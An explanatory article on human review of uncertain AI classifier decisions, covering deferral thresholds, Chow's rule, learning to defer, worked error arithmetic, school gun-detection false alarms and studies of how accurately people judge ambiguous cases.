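# Human Confirmation of Ambiguous AI Classifications as a Safeguard

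## What does it mean for a person to confirm an ambiguous classification?

In human confirmation of ambiguous AI classifications, software decides the clear cases and people check the doubtful ones. A classifier, meaning an automated system that assigns each case to a category such as "dangerous" or "safe", decides the cases it classifies with high confidence. The rest go to a reviewer, a person who confirms or overturns the category that the software proposes (the machine label). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such systems, cites work from 1970. The arrangement has since acquired several names, and *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists "selective classification" and "classification with abstention" among them. If the classifier's mistakes cluster among its doubtful cases, a few people can check those and leave the rest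 alone. How many of the mistakes they then catch is a separate question, and a hard one for outsiders to answer.

This arrangement is used in many fields. In hospitals, software scores scans for signs of disease and a radiologist reviews those it flags. Some breast screening programmes use software to sort mammograms and send the uncertain ones to radiologists. In police forces, face recognition software proposes a match for a photograph and an officer or examiner confirms it. Ecologists let a classifier sort pictures from wildlife cameras and check the unclear ones by eye. Online platforms send posts to human moderators when a filter cannot classify them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, recommends in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that welfare offices' eligibility software refer applications with conflicting income records to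 a person. AI developers use people in the same way to check the output of other AI systems. At Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, software searches camera footage for guns and a human makes "the final determination".

### One alert, from score to decision

On 20 October 2025, a camera filmed a student with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software from the company Omnilert, which searches the district's footage for objects resembling firearms, flagged him. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the incident, drawing partly on a lawsuit that four students later filed. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent. This figure is a confidence score, the classifier's estimate of how likely its label is to be right. Omnilert also sets a minimum score, or threshold, and its monitoring staff look at the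 alerts that meet it. They looked at this one and forwarded it.

According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, school safety officials then had two options. They could validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody would act. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and they had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had seen the original alert, nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, and the students allege that officers drew guns and handcuffed them. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that anyone who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The school system's staff had corrected the wrong label that Omnilert's staff let through, but a correction works only if everyone who handles the alert afterward acts on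 it.

Human confirmation seems to have failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, explains that analysts at the vendor, ZeroEyes, are supposed to confirm each alert before they notify anyone. The school still went into lockdown. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes an officer searching classrooms for a man in camouflage with a shouldered rifle.

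Both alarms were false positives, because the software labeled something a gun when there was no gun. The opposite error is a miss, in which the software labels a real gun harmless or does not flag it at all. People who review only alerts cannot correct a miss because they never see it. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges such a miss in a lawsuit against Omnilert, though no court has established it.

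The reliability of a 90 per cent confidence score depends on its calibration, meaning how closely the scores match how often the labels are right. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the alerts scored at 90 per cent show a real gun. According to the inspector general's figures for Baltimore County, as Matthews reports them, Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, 10,000 flags would lead to about 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four calls. These figures raise doubts about the calibration but don't prove that it is bad, because they combine alerts with every score, and some of the alerts involved replica weapons, where the software had arguably detected what it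 was built to detect.

The gun detectors send people everything above a threshold. In the usual textbook version, people get the middle of the scale instead. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the rule in a compact form. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to category $i$ for case $x$. Its confidence is the largest of these,

$$r(x) = \max_i \pi_i(x),$$

and the classifier gives up the case whenever $r(x) < t$, where $t$ is the threshold. Suppose there are two categories and $t$ is 0.9. A case with a probability of "dangerous" above 0.9 gets the label "dangerous" automatically, one below 0.1 gets "safe", and everything between goes to a person. That range of scores is the ambiguous band, and the handing over is called deferral. A wrong label with a score outside the band is a confident error. No reviewer ever sees it.

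### Why a case is ambiguous

Nobody can tell from a low score alone why it is low, and what a reviewer can do about it depends largely on the reason.

Sometimes a classification is ambiguous because the evidence is poor, as when the picture is blurred or the object is half hidden behind a door. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an introduction to the distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) gives a low-resolution image as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. More training data does not remove this uncertainty, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, because the information that would separate the categories is missing from the input. A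 reviewer who looks at the same blurred frame lacks that information too. More evidence would help, such as the next few seconds of video, a view from a second camera, or a phone call to the school.

In other cases the evidence is good but the classifier has not learned to use it. The training data may have held few similar examples, as with groups under-represented in face recognition datasets. A sensor may have broken, or the world may have changed since training. Hendrickx and colleagues call deferral on such grounds novelty rejection. They also describe models too simple to capture the true pattern, which keep making mistakes however many examples they are trained on. A person can help a lot in these cases. For example, a music teacher can recognise a clarinet even if the software was never trained on one. But the person can only help if the case reaches them. The EDPS warns that automated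 systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on.

Some categories have no agreed boundary. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) contrasts whether an image contains a bird, which people mostly agree on, with whether a comment is toxic. Two careful readers can disagree about toxicity without either making a mistake. Plank reserves the word "error" for differences that come from things like lapses of attention, and calls the rest human label variation. She cites work on people's judgements about language that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the data.

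The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as having "multiple plausible answers", which covers both the blurred photograph and the contested comment, but human review needs to distinguish them. Someone can find out what the blurred photograph shows by going to look. There may be nothing more to find out about the contested comment, and then there is no right answer to check a label against. If the reviewer disagrees with the machine, we can say only that their labels differ. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes how this problem distorts tests of AI systems that rate the output of other AI systems. The usual procedure reduces several people's ratings to one "gold label" and counts how often the AI agrees with it, which is misleading when more than one rating was correct.

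An organisation can settle an ambiguous case with a rule, as a school district might by deciding that a replica pistol counts as a gun. There is then a right answer, and a reviewer can catch departures from it. But a high rate of "errors caught" then measures how well the reviewer applies the rule, and is little evidence of whether the rule itself is sensible.

### What the reviewer does

"Human review" covers at least three jobs, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

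The school officials in Baltimore County saw the software's label and an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon, and had to approve or cancel the label. This is quick, but it leaves the reviewer open to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other available evidence. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept its output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

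A reviewer can also judge the case afresh, without seeing the label. In the first round of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, online workers researched whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate, without seeing the verdict of the AI system that had rated the same sentences. (In later rounds, other workers saw various parts of the system's output.) The first-round workers gave a second opinion, not strictly a confirmation, and the researchers used it in place of the system's verdict wherever the system's confidence was low. Judging afresh takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job again.

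A person supervising a stream of automated decisions watches them individually or as totals on a dashboard, and steps in when something looks wrong. This also differs from confirmation, in which the system picks out a case and asks the person about it. In principle the supervisor can correct any error, but in practice they have to notice it first.

Several kinds of oversight can take place in one hospital. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review its flags and probability scores, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for a slow decline in the software's performance. The paper also describes three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI reaches the limit of its competence,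 detecting and overriding its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. Confirming an ambiguous case combines parts of the first two. The software hands the case to a person, as in a takeover, but usually with a label attached, and the person has to work out whether the label is wrong. Some laws require human oversight of high-risk AI, but Gaube and colleagues note that calls for oversight typically don't specify what it should involve.

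### Counting the errors that review corrects

Two quantities settle how many of the classifier's errors a reviewer puts right. Reach is the share of all the classifier's errors that the system sends to a reviewer. The catch rate is the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer corrects. Multiplied, they give

$$\text{share of errors corrected} = \text{reach} \times \text{catch rate}.$$

A hypothetical classifier labels 10,000 cases as dangerous or safe and gets 500 wrong. It defers 1,000 cases to a reviewer, including 300 of the 500 errors, so its reach is 60 per cent. The reviewer corrects 210 of those 300, a catch rate of 70 per cent, and therefore 42 per cent of all errors (0.6 × 0.7). An organisation that knew only the catch rate might well believe that its reviewers correct most errors. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 200 errors uncorrected, because the classifier was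 confident about those cases and did not defer them.

This still overstates the benefit of review, because reviewers also overturn correct labels. If the reviewer overturns one in ten of the band's 700 correct labels, that adds 70 errors, and the net benefit is 210 − 70 = 140.

| | Cases | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | 9,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Inside the band | 1,000 | 300 | 160 |
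| All cases | 10,000 | 500 | 360 |

The error rate falls from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent, a real gain but a much smaller one than "a human checks the doubtful cases" might suggest. If the reviewer wrongly changed three in ten correct labels instead of one in ten, the 210 new errors would cancel out the 210 corrections, and the error rate would stay at 5 per cent.

Widening the band does not necessarily help either. Suppose the classifier defers 2,000 cases containing 400 of the errors, so that reach rises to 80 per cent. With the same reviewer, corrections rise to 280, but the reviewer also spoils one in ten of the 1,600 correct labels, or 160. The net benefit drops to 120, for twice the work. The classifier had labelled most of the added cases correctly, so a fallible reviewer did more harm than good among them. Whether that matters depends on how serious each kind of error is. These sums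 count a missed gun and a false alarm over a bag of crisps as one error each, but a school might accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

The DeepMind study provides real numbers for the same calculation. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict as the label, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. They describe the scores as "fairly well-calibrated". The 280 sentences that scored 0.62 or lower went to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The difference is about 30 sentences, enough to raise accuracy on the full set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

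Those 30 are a net figure. They could come from 40 corrections and 10 spoiled labels, or from 80 corrections and 50 spoiled labels, and the catch rate would be twice as high in the second case. We can't tell which happened from the two accuracy figures alone. We would also need to know which sentences the people and the machine both got wrong.

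## Which of the classifier's errors reach the reviewer?

When an organisation chooses a rule for which cases to defer, it largely determines which of the classifier's errors reach a human reviewer. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Chow assigned a penalty to deferral as well as to errors, and worked out when deferring carries a smaller penalty than risking an error.

### Chow's rule

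Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and passing a case to a person costs $c$, whatever the case is. Write $\eta_y(x)$ for the probability that case $x$ belongs to category $y$. A classifier that picks the most probable category is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$, so this is also the average cost of letting it decide. Deferring costs no more than deciding when

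$$1 - \max_y \eta_y(x) \ge c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_y \eta_y(x) \le 1 - c.$$

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) work this out for two categories in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. The ambiguous band for $p$, the probability of "dangerous", runs from $c$ to $1-c$, so with $c = 0.2$ it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The band from 0.1 to 0.9 in the earlier example corresponds to $c = 0.1$, which would suit someone willing to have ten cases reviewed to avoid one error. If $c$ is above 0.5 the band disappears, because the estimated chance of error when picking the likelier of two categories is at most half.

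The same reasoning applies to monetary costs. Let $w_r$ be the cost of a deferral, $w_e$ the cost of a wrong label and $w_c$ the cost of a right one.

 Chow's threshold then depends on a ratio of these costs, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets out. The classifier should defer when its chance of being wrong exceeds

$$\frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c}.$$

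If a review costs £5, a wrong label £100 and a right one nothing, review is worth its cost when the chance of a wrong label is above 5 per cent, so every case scoring below 0.95 goes to a person. If a wrong label costs only £20, the threshold drops to 0.75.

This still treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which a school would not. Suppose a missed gun counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 10 and a review as 2. Labelling a case "safe" then has an average loss of $100p$, and labelling it "dangerous" has an average loss of $10(1-p)$. A review has a smaller loss than either when $p$ lies between 0.02 and 0.8. This range is lopsided, so a case goes to a person even when the classifier is 95 per cent sure that it is harmless. Few organisations could defend exact figures for these losses, but any threshold they choose implies some.

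Chow also worked out how many errors each extra deferral removes. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve of errors against deferrals equals the error probability at which the classifier starts to defer. If the scores are accurate, the last 100 cases to enter the band contain about 40 errors at a threshold of 0.6 and about five at 0.95. Most of the errors that reach the reviewer therefore come from the first hours of review added as the band widens.

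### When reviewers make mistakes too

Chow's $c$ is the same for every case, but reviewers find some cases much harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed an alternative, learning to defer, which takes the reviewer's likely mistakes into account. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, the system should defer case $x$ when

$$\Pr(\text{reviewer wrong} \mid x) < \Pr(\text{classifier wrong} \mid x).$$

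A classifier might be 70 per cent sure of its answer on each of two images. One shows a clarinet in good light, and reviewers get such images right 95 per cent of the time. The other is a blur, and reviewers get such images right 60 per cent of the time. Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ sends both to a reviewer, while learning to defer sends only the clarinet. Learning to defer would also send a case on which the classifier is 90 per cent sure, if reviewers get that sort of case right 99 per cent of the time. Chow's rule with the same $c$ would let the classifier decide that case, and a mistake there would be a confident error. If reviewers were equally reliable on every case, the two rules would be the same when $c$ equalled the reviewers' error rate.

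Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe Mozannar and Sontag's method as adding a "defer" category to the classifier's options. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, points out that learning to defer assumes the expert's accuracy is known. That accuracy is hard to measure, because somebody has to collect reviewers' answers on many cases where the truth is known, and the answers go out of date. In the Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues found that unassisted raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time in the first wave and 82.7 per cent in a later one, after practice. A rule fitted to the first wave would have sent the later raters too few cases.

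### The DeepMind study, counted in errors

Jain and colleagues used a single threshold on the classifier's confidence. The classifier was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select quotations and rate each claim. The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

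In the first wave, before any test of AI assistance, 475 online workers rated the same sentences unaided. Each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings, and the researchers took the most common one, counting ties as "inaccurate". This vote was right on 80.6 per cent of the sentences, against 87.7 per cent for the classifier. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7 per cent for what seems to be the same vote. People come out behind the classifier either way.)

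People who are less accurate than the classifier overall can still help if they are more accurate on the cases they receive. On the 280 deferred sentences, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the classifier. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rounded accuracy percentages, so each could be off by a sentence or two.

| Classifier's confidence | Sentences | Errors before review | Errors after review |
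|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

Of the classifier's 236 errors, 111 reached the reviewers, or about 47 per cent. The 280 deferred sentences made up 15 per cent of the total, and the same number picked at random would have contained about 34 errors. But about 125 wrong labels were confident errors, so even flawless reviewers would have raised the combined accuracy only to about 93.5 per cent. The actual reviewers raised it to 89.3 per cent, a net gain of about 30 sentences, or 13 per cent of the classifier's errors. About three in five of the 205 remaining errors had never reached the reviewers.

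Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 for being among the best thresholds on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. The same threshold gave 90.3 per cent when more practised people rated the sentences in a later wave, so the gain did not depend on one set of human votes. But the sentences and the classifier's scores were the same both times, and a new batch of sentences would be a harder test.

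A classifier for a different task had a somewhat higher reach. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) sorts reviews of scientific papers into those written by people, those written by people and polished by an AI, and those written by an AI. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it decides 79 per cent of them automatically and gets 94.7 per cent of those right, so confident errors amount to about 4 per cent of all reviews. If the test set had the same mix of categories as the full dataset, the classifier mislabelled about 12 per cent overall, which puts reach at about two thirds (again a calculated figure). The wrong labels had an average confidence of 0.72, which is below the threshold, but about a third of them were above it and so would not reach a reviewer.

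### Widening the band

A higher threshold would have sent some of the 125 confident errors in the DeepMind study to people, but too high a threshold would have removed the benefit of human review. Raising it from 0.62 to 0.75 would have sent people 611 sentences instead of 280. Jain and colleagues found that combining the human vote with the classifier beat the classifier alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. By that point, the human vote had made enough correct labels wrong among the added sentences to cancel the whole gain of 30.

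Sending every sentence to people means that all of the classifier's errors reach them, but the result is worse than sending none. The human vote was wrong on about 372 of the 1,918 sentences, while the classifier was wrong on 236. On the 1,638 sentences outside the original band, people were wrong on about 292 and the classifier on 125. If the appendix's higher figure for human accuracy is correct, people were still wrong on about 213 of these.

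A short calculation shows where to stop. Let $k$ be the catch rate and $q$ the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Among cases that the classifier gets right with probability $s$, review corrects $(1-s)k$ of the labels and spoils $sq$. It does more good than harm when

$$s < \frac{k}{k+q}.$$

The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section caught 70 per cent of wrong labels and overturned 10 per cent of correct ones, so the break-even point is a classifier accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Adding cases to the wider band did harm because the classifier was already right on 90 per cent of them. A reviewer who caught 90 per cent of wrong labels and overturned 2 per cent of correct ones could usefully check cases where the classifier's accuracy was as high as almost 98 per cent. For a reviewer who caught 50 per cent and overturned 30 per cent, the limit would be 62.5 per cent.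 An organisation that has never measured $k$ and $q$ can only guess at the right width for the band, which depends on the people as much as on the software.

### How wrong labels get high scores

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates it for other measures of loss, but the rule still uses the true probabilities of the categories. Nobody knows these, so a working system has to use the classifier's estimates, and errors in those estimates affect which of the classifier's mistakes reach the reviewer.

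In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) work through an example with two categories. The classifier decides cases it should have deferred when it overestimates the probability of the first category, and defers cases it should have decided when it underestimates the probability of the second. No single threshold corrects both errors, because raising it to defer more of the overconfident labels also sends reviewers more of the underconfident ones. Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each category.

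The researchers tested separate thresholds on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers that sorted pixels into five types such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy on the pixels that the classifiers kept than a single threshold did. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test pixels themselves, and five adjustable numbers will rarely fit a dataset worse than one, so the experiment is less convincing than the argument for separate thresholds.

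Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. With $c = 0.2$, the rule depends only on whether $p$ is above 0.8, below 0.2 or between them, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't matter. They therefore train one classifier with a heavy penalty for false alarms, which makes it label a case "dangerous" only when $p$ is above 0.8, and another with a heavy penalty for misses, which makes it label a case "safe" only when $p$ is below 0.2. If neither classifier applies its label, the system defers. A confident error is still possible, since either classifier can be wrong about which side of its threshold a case falls on.

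Developers often try to correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. If cases go to review when their confidence is below a fixed threshold of 0.9, this can move overconfident labels below the threshold, so that more errors reach the reviewer. But with two categories, it leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a team that reviews the least confident 10 per cent would get the same cases as before.

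Maganti's experiment shows how much the share of errors deferred for review can depend on how uncertainty is measured. His software marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, pixel by pixel. He compared two measures of its uncertainty. The first runs the model 30 times with random parts of it switched off and looks for disagreement, and the second compares the model's answers on six flipped or rotated copies of the image. When the system deferred the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image, those pixels included about 57 per cent of the errors with the first method and 85 per cent with the second (calculated from his error rates). Temperature scaling did not improve either method's ability to tell wrong pixels from right ones. Maganti attributes the second method's advantage to errors clustering at vessel edges and thin tips, where flipping or rotating the image tends to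 change the answer. The main test had only 20 images, and no clinician reviewed the deferred pixels, so the experiment does not measure the value of review.

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Softmax, a common way of converting raw scores to probabilities, makes each category's probability proportional to the exponential of its raw score. Raw scores of 4 for "gun" and 0 for "no gun" become a probability of 98 per cent for "gun". The calculation compares the categories with each other but doesn't check whether the image resembles anything in the training data. If a clarinet produces the same raw scores as a rifle, it also gets 98 per cent. The DeepMind classifier's confidence has a similar weakness, because it measures how often repeated runs agree. If every run relied on the same mistaken web page, the label would be wrong and the confidence would be 1.

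It is less clear how often this happens. When Duarte and colleagues tested their software on reviews from AI models that were not in its training data, the share of fully AI-written reviews it detected fell from 91 to 67 per cent. That is a large increase in errors, but we can't tell from it how many were confident errors, because that depends on the scores. Maganti got more encouraging results with software trained on one set of retinal photographs and applied to two others, one of them of children's eyes. The quality of its vessel maps fell, but its uncertainty still identified the wrong pixels nearly as well as before. These were all photographs of retinas, though, and the same might not hold for an entirely new kind of input.

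### Thresholds set by staffing

The number of reviewers limits where many organisations can set the threshold. Fumera and colleagues account for this by seeking the highest accuracy that keeps deferrals under a fixed limit. In the DeepMind data, workers averaged about 25 ratings an hour, so at 5.5 ratings per sentence the 280 deferred sentences would take about 61 hours. The 611 sentences at or below 0.75 would take about 133 hours, and the full set about 419. In 30 hours, people could check about 140 sentences. Even if half the labels on those were wrong, reach would be about 30 per cent.

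A fixed quota also works poorly when difficulty varies. Maganti notes that deferring the same share of every image wastes review on the easy ones and may still defer too little of the hard ones. A fixed daily quota has the same problem. Suppose that reviewers can check 100 cases a day and that the classifier normally makes 50 errors a day, 30 of them among the 100 cases it is least sure of, so reach is 60 per cent. If a camera fault raises the number of errors to 200 a day, reach cannot exceed 50 per cent even if every case reviewed is an error, and at least 100 wrong labels a day go out unchecked.

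## How well do people judge ambiguous cases on their own?

Reviewers correct fewer wrong labels and overturn more right ones if the cases that are hard for the classifier are also hard for people. That seems to have been true in the Google DeepMind study, where online workers who had not seen the machine's label were less accurate on the deferred sentences than on the full set.

### Sensitivity and criterion

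Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose a reviewer judges how gun-like each object in a set of security images looks. Guns give a stronger impression on average, but some guns look less gun-like than some clarinets. In the standard version, the strength of these impressions follows two bell curves with the same spread, one for guns and one for harmless objects. Sensitivity, or $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the reviewer says "gun".

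Let $H$ be the share of guns that the reviewer calls guns and $F$ the share of harmless objects that they call guns. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the peaks. With equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, a reviewer with a neutral criterion is right about 84 per cent of the time at $d' = 2$ and 69 per cent at $d' = 1$.

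An instruction such as "if in doubt, say gun" moves the criterion but leaves the sensitivity where it was. To catch 90 per cent of the guns, a reviewer with $d' = 1$ would have to raise a false alarm on 61 per cent of the harmless objects. At $d' = 2$ the figure is 24 per cent. (The criterion also tends to shift when guns are rare, which matters for long shifts of monitoring.)

These numbers can be used in the break-even formula for review if the reviewer judges each case afresh with a neutral criterion and finds the classifier's mistakes no harder to judge than its correct labels. At $d' = 1$, the reviewer corrects 69 per cent of wrong labels and overturns 31 per cent of right ones, so review improves accuracy only if the classifier is right on fewer than 69 per cent of the reviewed cases. At $d' = 2$, the limit is 84 per cent.

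Effort improves a reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell one category from another, only as far as the available information allows. A second look at a sharp image can help, but if a clarinet and a rifle would produce the same blur, even a careful reviewer can do no better than guess whichever is more common.

### Disagreement among competent judges

Images that AI models misdiagnose can be hard for experienced doctors too. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed 80 pictures of skin lesions that five neural networks had all got right and 190 that all five had got wrong. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right on 66.2 per cent of the first group and 29.6 per cent of the second. They also agreed with each other less on the second group. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance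 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The paper's rates imply that $d'$ for melanoma, which measures how well the dermatologists told it from other lesions, fell from about 2.4 to about 0.5, although the first group had only ten melanomas with a majority diagnosis.

Wrong reference labels are probably not the main cause of this pattern, although they could produce it. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of them. Part of the decline came from 18 blurred or low-quality images that the dermatologists had trouble with. The difficult images are also harder than those in a typical ambiguous band, which would include many cases that the classifier labelled correctly.

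Pathologists reading breast biopsies show a similar decline. Their concordance is 75.3 per cent overall but 48 per cent for atypia, a borderline finding, according to earlier research that Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The paper analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI systems' answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the cases. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine was unsettled. This suggests that supplying the missing facts would help more than asking the physicians to think harder, though such gaps accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Dismissing a few bad reviewers would not help much either, since removing the votes of seven physicians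 whose marking was out of line lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Content moderators also have to interpret rules. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million actions by moderators on Reddit and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case. Almost half of those actions belonged to cases involving a bot, so disputes only between people made up about 7 per cent of all actions. That probably understates how often moderators would disagree, because a case counted as disputed only if at least two moderators acted on it in conflicting ways, and many posts may have been seen by only one. The sample also consisted mainly of political and controversial communities, which may have raised the figure.

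Raw agreement can make moderators look more consistent than they are. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam for more than 97 per cent of posts. But almost none of the posts were scams, so most of this agreement was easy, and average kappa across languages was only 0.25, compared with 0.50 for hate speech. Detailed guidelines don't eliminate disagreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators used guidelines that they had refined together on a first batch of posts. They then agreed on every post in a "safe" set but disagreed on 163 posts in a "moderated" set. According to *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), people can also easily misjudge a correctly labelled image when the answer depends on a small clause in the policy.

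People disagree even about ordinary objects if the picture is poor enough. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, an early large study, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked people to sort 10,000 tiny colour images into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck". They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. They chose low-resolution images because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. They then trained classifiers on the full spread of answers for each image, rather than on only the most popular answer.

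*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reused these judgements and found that people were unanimous on only 35.7 per cent of the images, while eight classifiers all agreed on 83.5 per cent. With so many people judging each image, even rare slips make unanimity uncommon. If every image were perfectly clear and each person clicked the wrong button 2 per cent of the time, 51 people would be unanimous on about 36 per cent of images. Random slips do not explain all the disagreement, however, since the minority votes clustered on similar animals, such as deer and horses. Slips are an even less likely explanation for the paper's second dataset, of facial expressions, where at most ten people judged each face and were unanimous on only 28 per cent.

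A case that is ambiguous to a classifier may be clear to people. Singh and Pakrashi found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that the relation can reverse in content moderation, where a model may be most confident about contested posts such as satire and reclaimed slurs. The cases a classifier marks as ambiguous will therefore include some that reviewers find easy and omit some they would disagree about.

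### An experiment with synthetic evidence

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured unaided accuracy, confidence and speed in the same experiment. They showed 136 adults without forensic training images like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. Each person saw ten real photographs and ten AI-generated images, and judged each one "real", "synthetic" or "unsure".

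People were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding "unsure" answers. They recognised 65.4 per cent of the synthetic images and mistook 35.8 per cent of the real ones for synthetic, which implies a $d'$ of about 0.76 and an almost neutral criterion. The recognition rate for synthetic images ranged from 93 per cent for the easiest generator to 48.5 per cent for the hardest, which is no better than chance.

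The criterion also varied with the subject of the photograph. People called 71 per cent of synthetic receipts synthetic, but also 51 per cent of real ones. For damaged electronics, the figures were 57 and 31 per cent. Sensitivity was low for both (about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics), but people were much more inclined to call a receipt fake. Their written reasons often mentioned creases and warping, which are normal in printed paper. Training could teach people not to treat these as signs of a fake, but it would not help them detect a synthetic image with no visible flaw.

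Slower responses were not more accurate. Accuracy was 72 per cent among the fastest fifth of responses, which took about 12 seconds, and 61 per cent among the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. People presumably spend longer on images they find hard, so this doesn't prove that deliberation reduces accuracy. Still, a slow answer is a warning sign, and an employer who required at least a minute per case could not count on better answers. People did not improve with practice, as accuracy was about the same in the first five trials (63 per cent) as in the last five (64 per cent). Twenty images are too few to show the effects of fatigue.

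### Do people know when they are unsure?

People can tell to some extent when their judgements are likely to be right. In the same experiment, they rated their confidence from 1 ("guessing") to 7 ("completely certain"), and accuracy rose from about 30 per cent at a rating of 2 to 82 per cent at 7. An organisation could use such ratings to decide which judgements to review.

The ratings were still too high, so Tan and colleagues' description of them as well calibrated seems generous. By their conversion of ratings into probabilities, the average rating of 5.18 corresponds to an expected accuracy of about 85 per cent, which is about 20 percentage points above the actual accuracy. When people rated themselves "completely certain", they were wrong almost one time in five.

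They also chose "unsure" in only 146 of 2,720 answers, or 5 per cent, and got about a third of the others wrong. If they had guessed at random on the "unsure" images, overall accuracy would have been about 64 per cent, less than a point lower. An "unsure" button cannot do much when people use it this rarely and still make so many errors.

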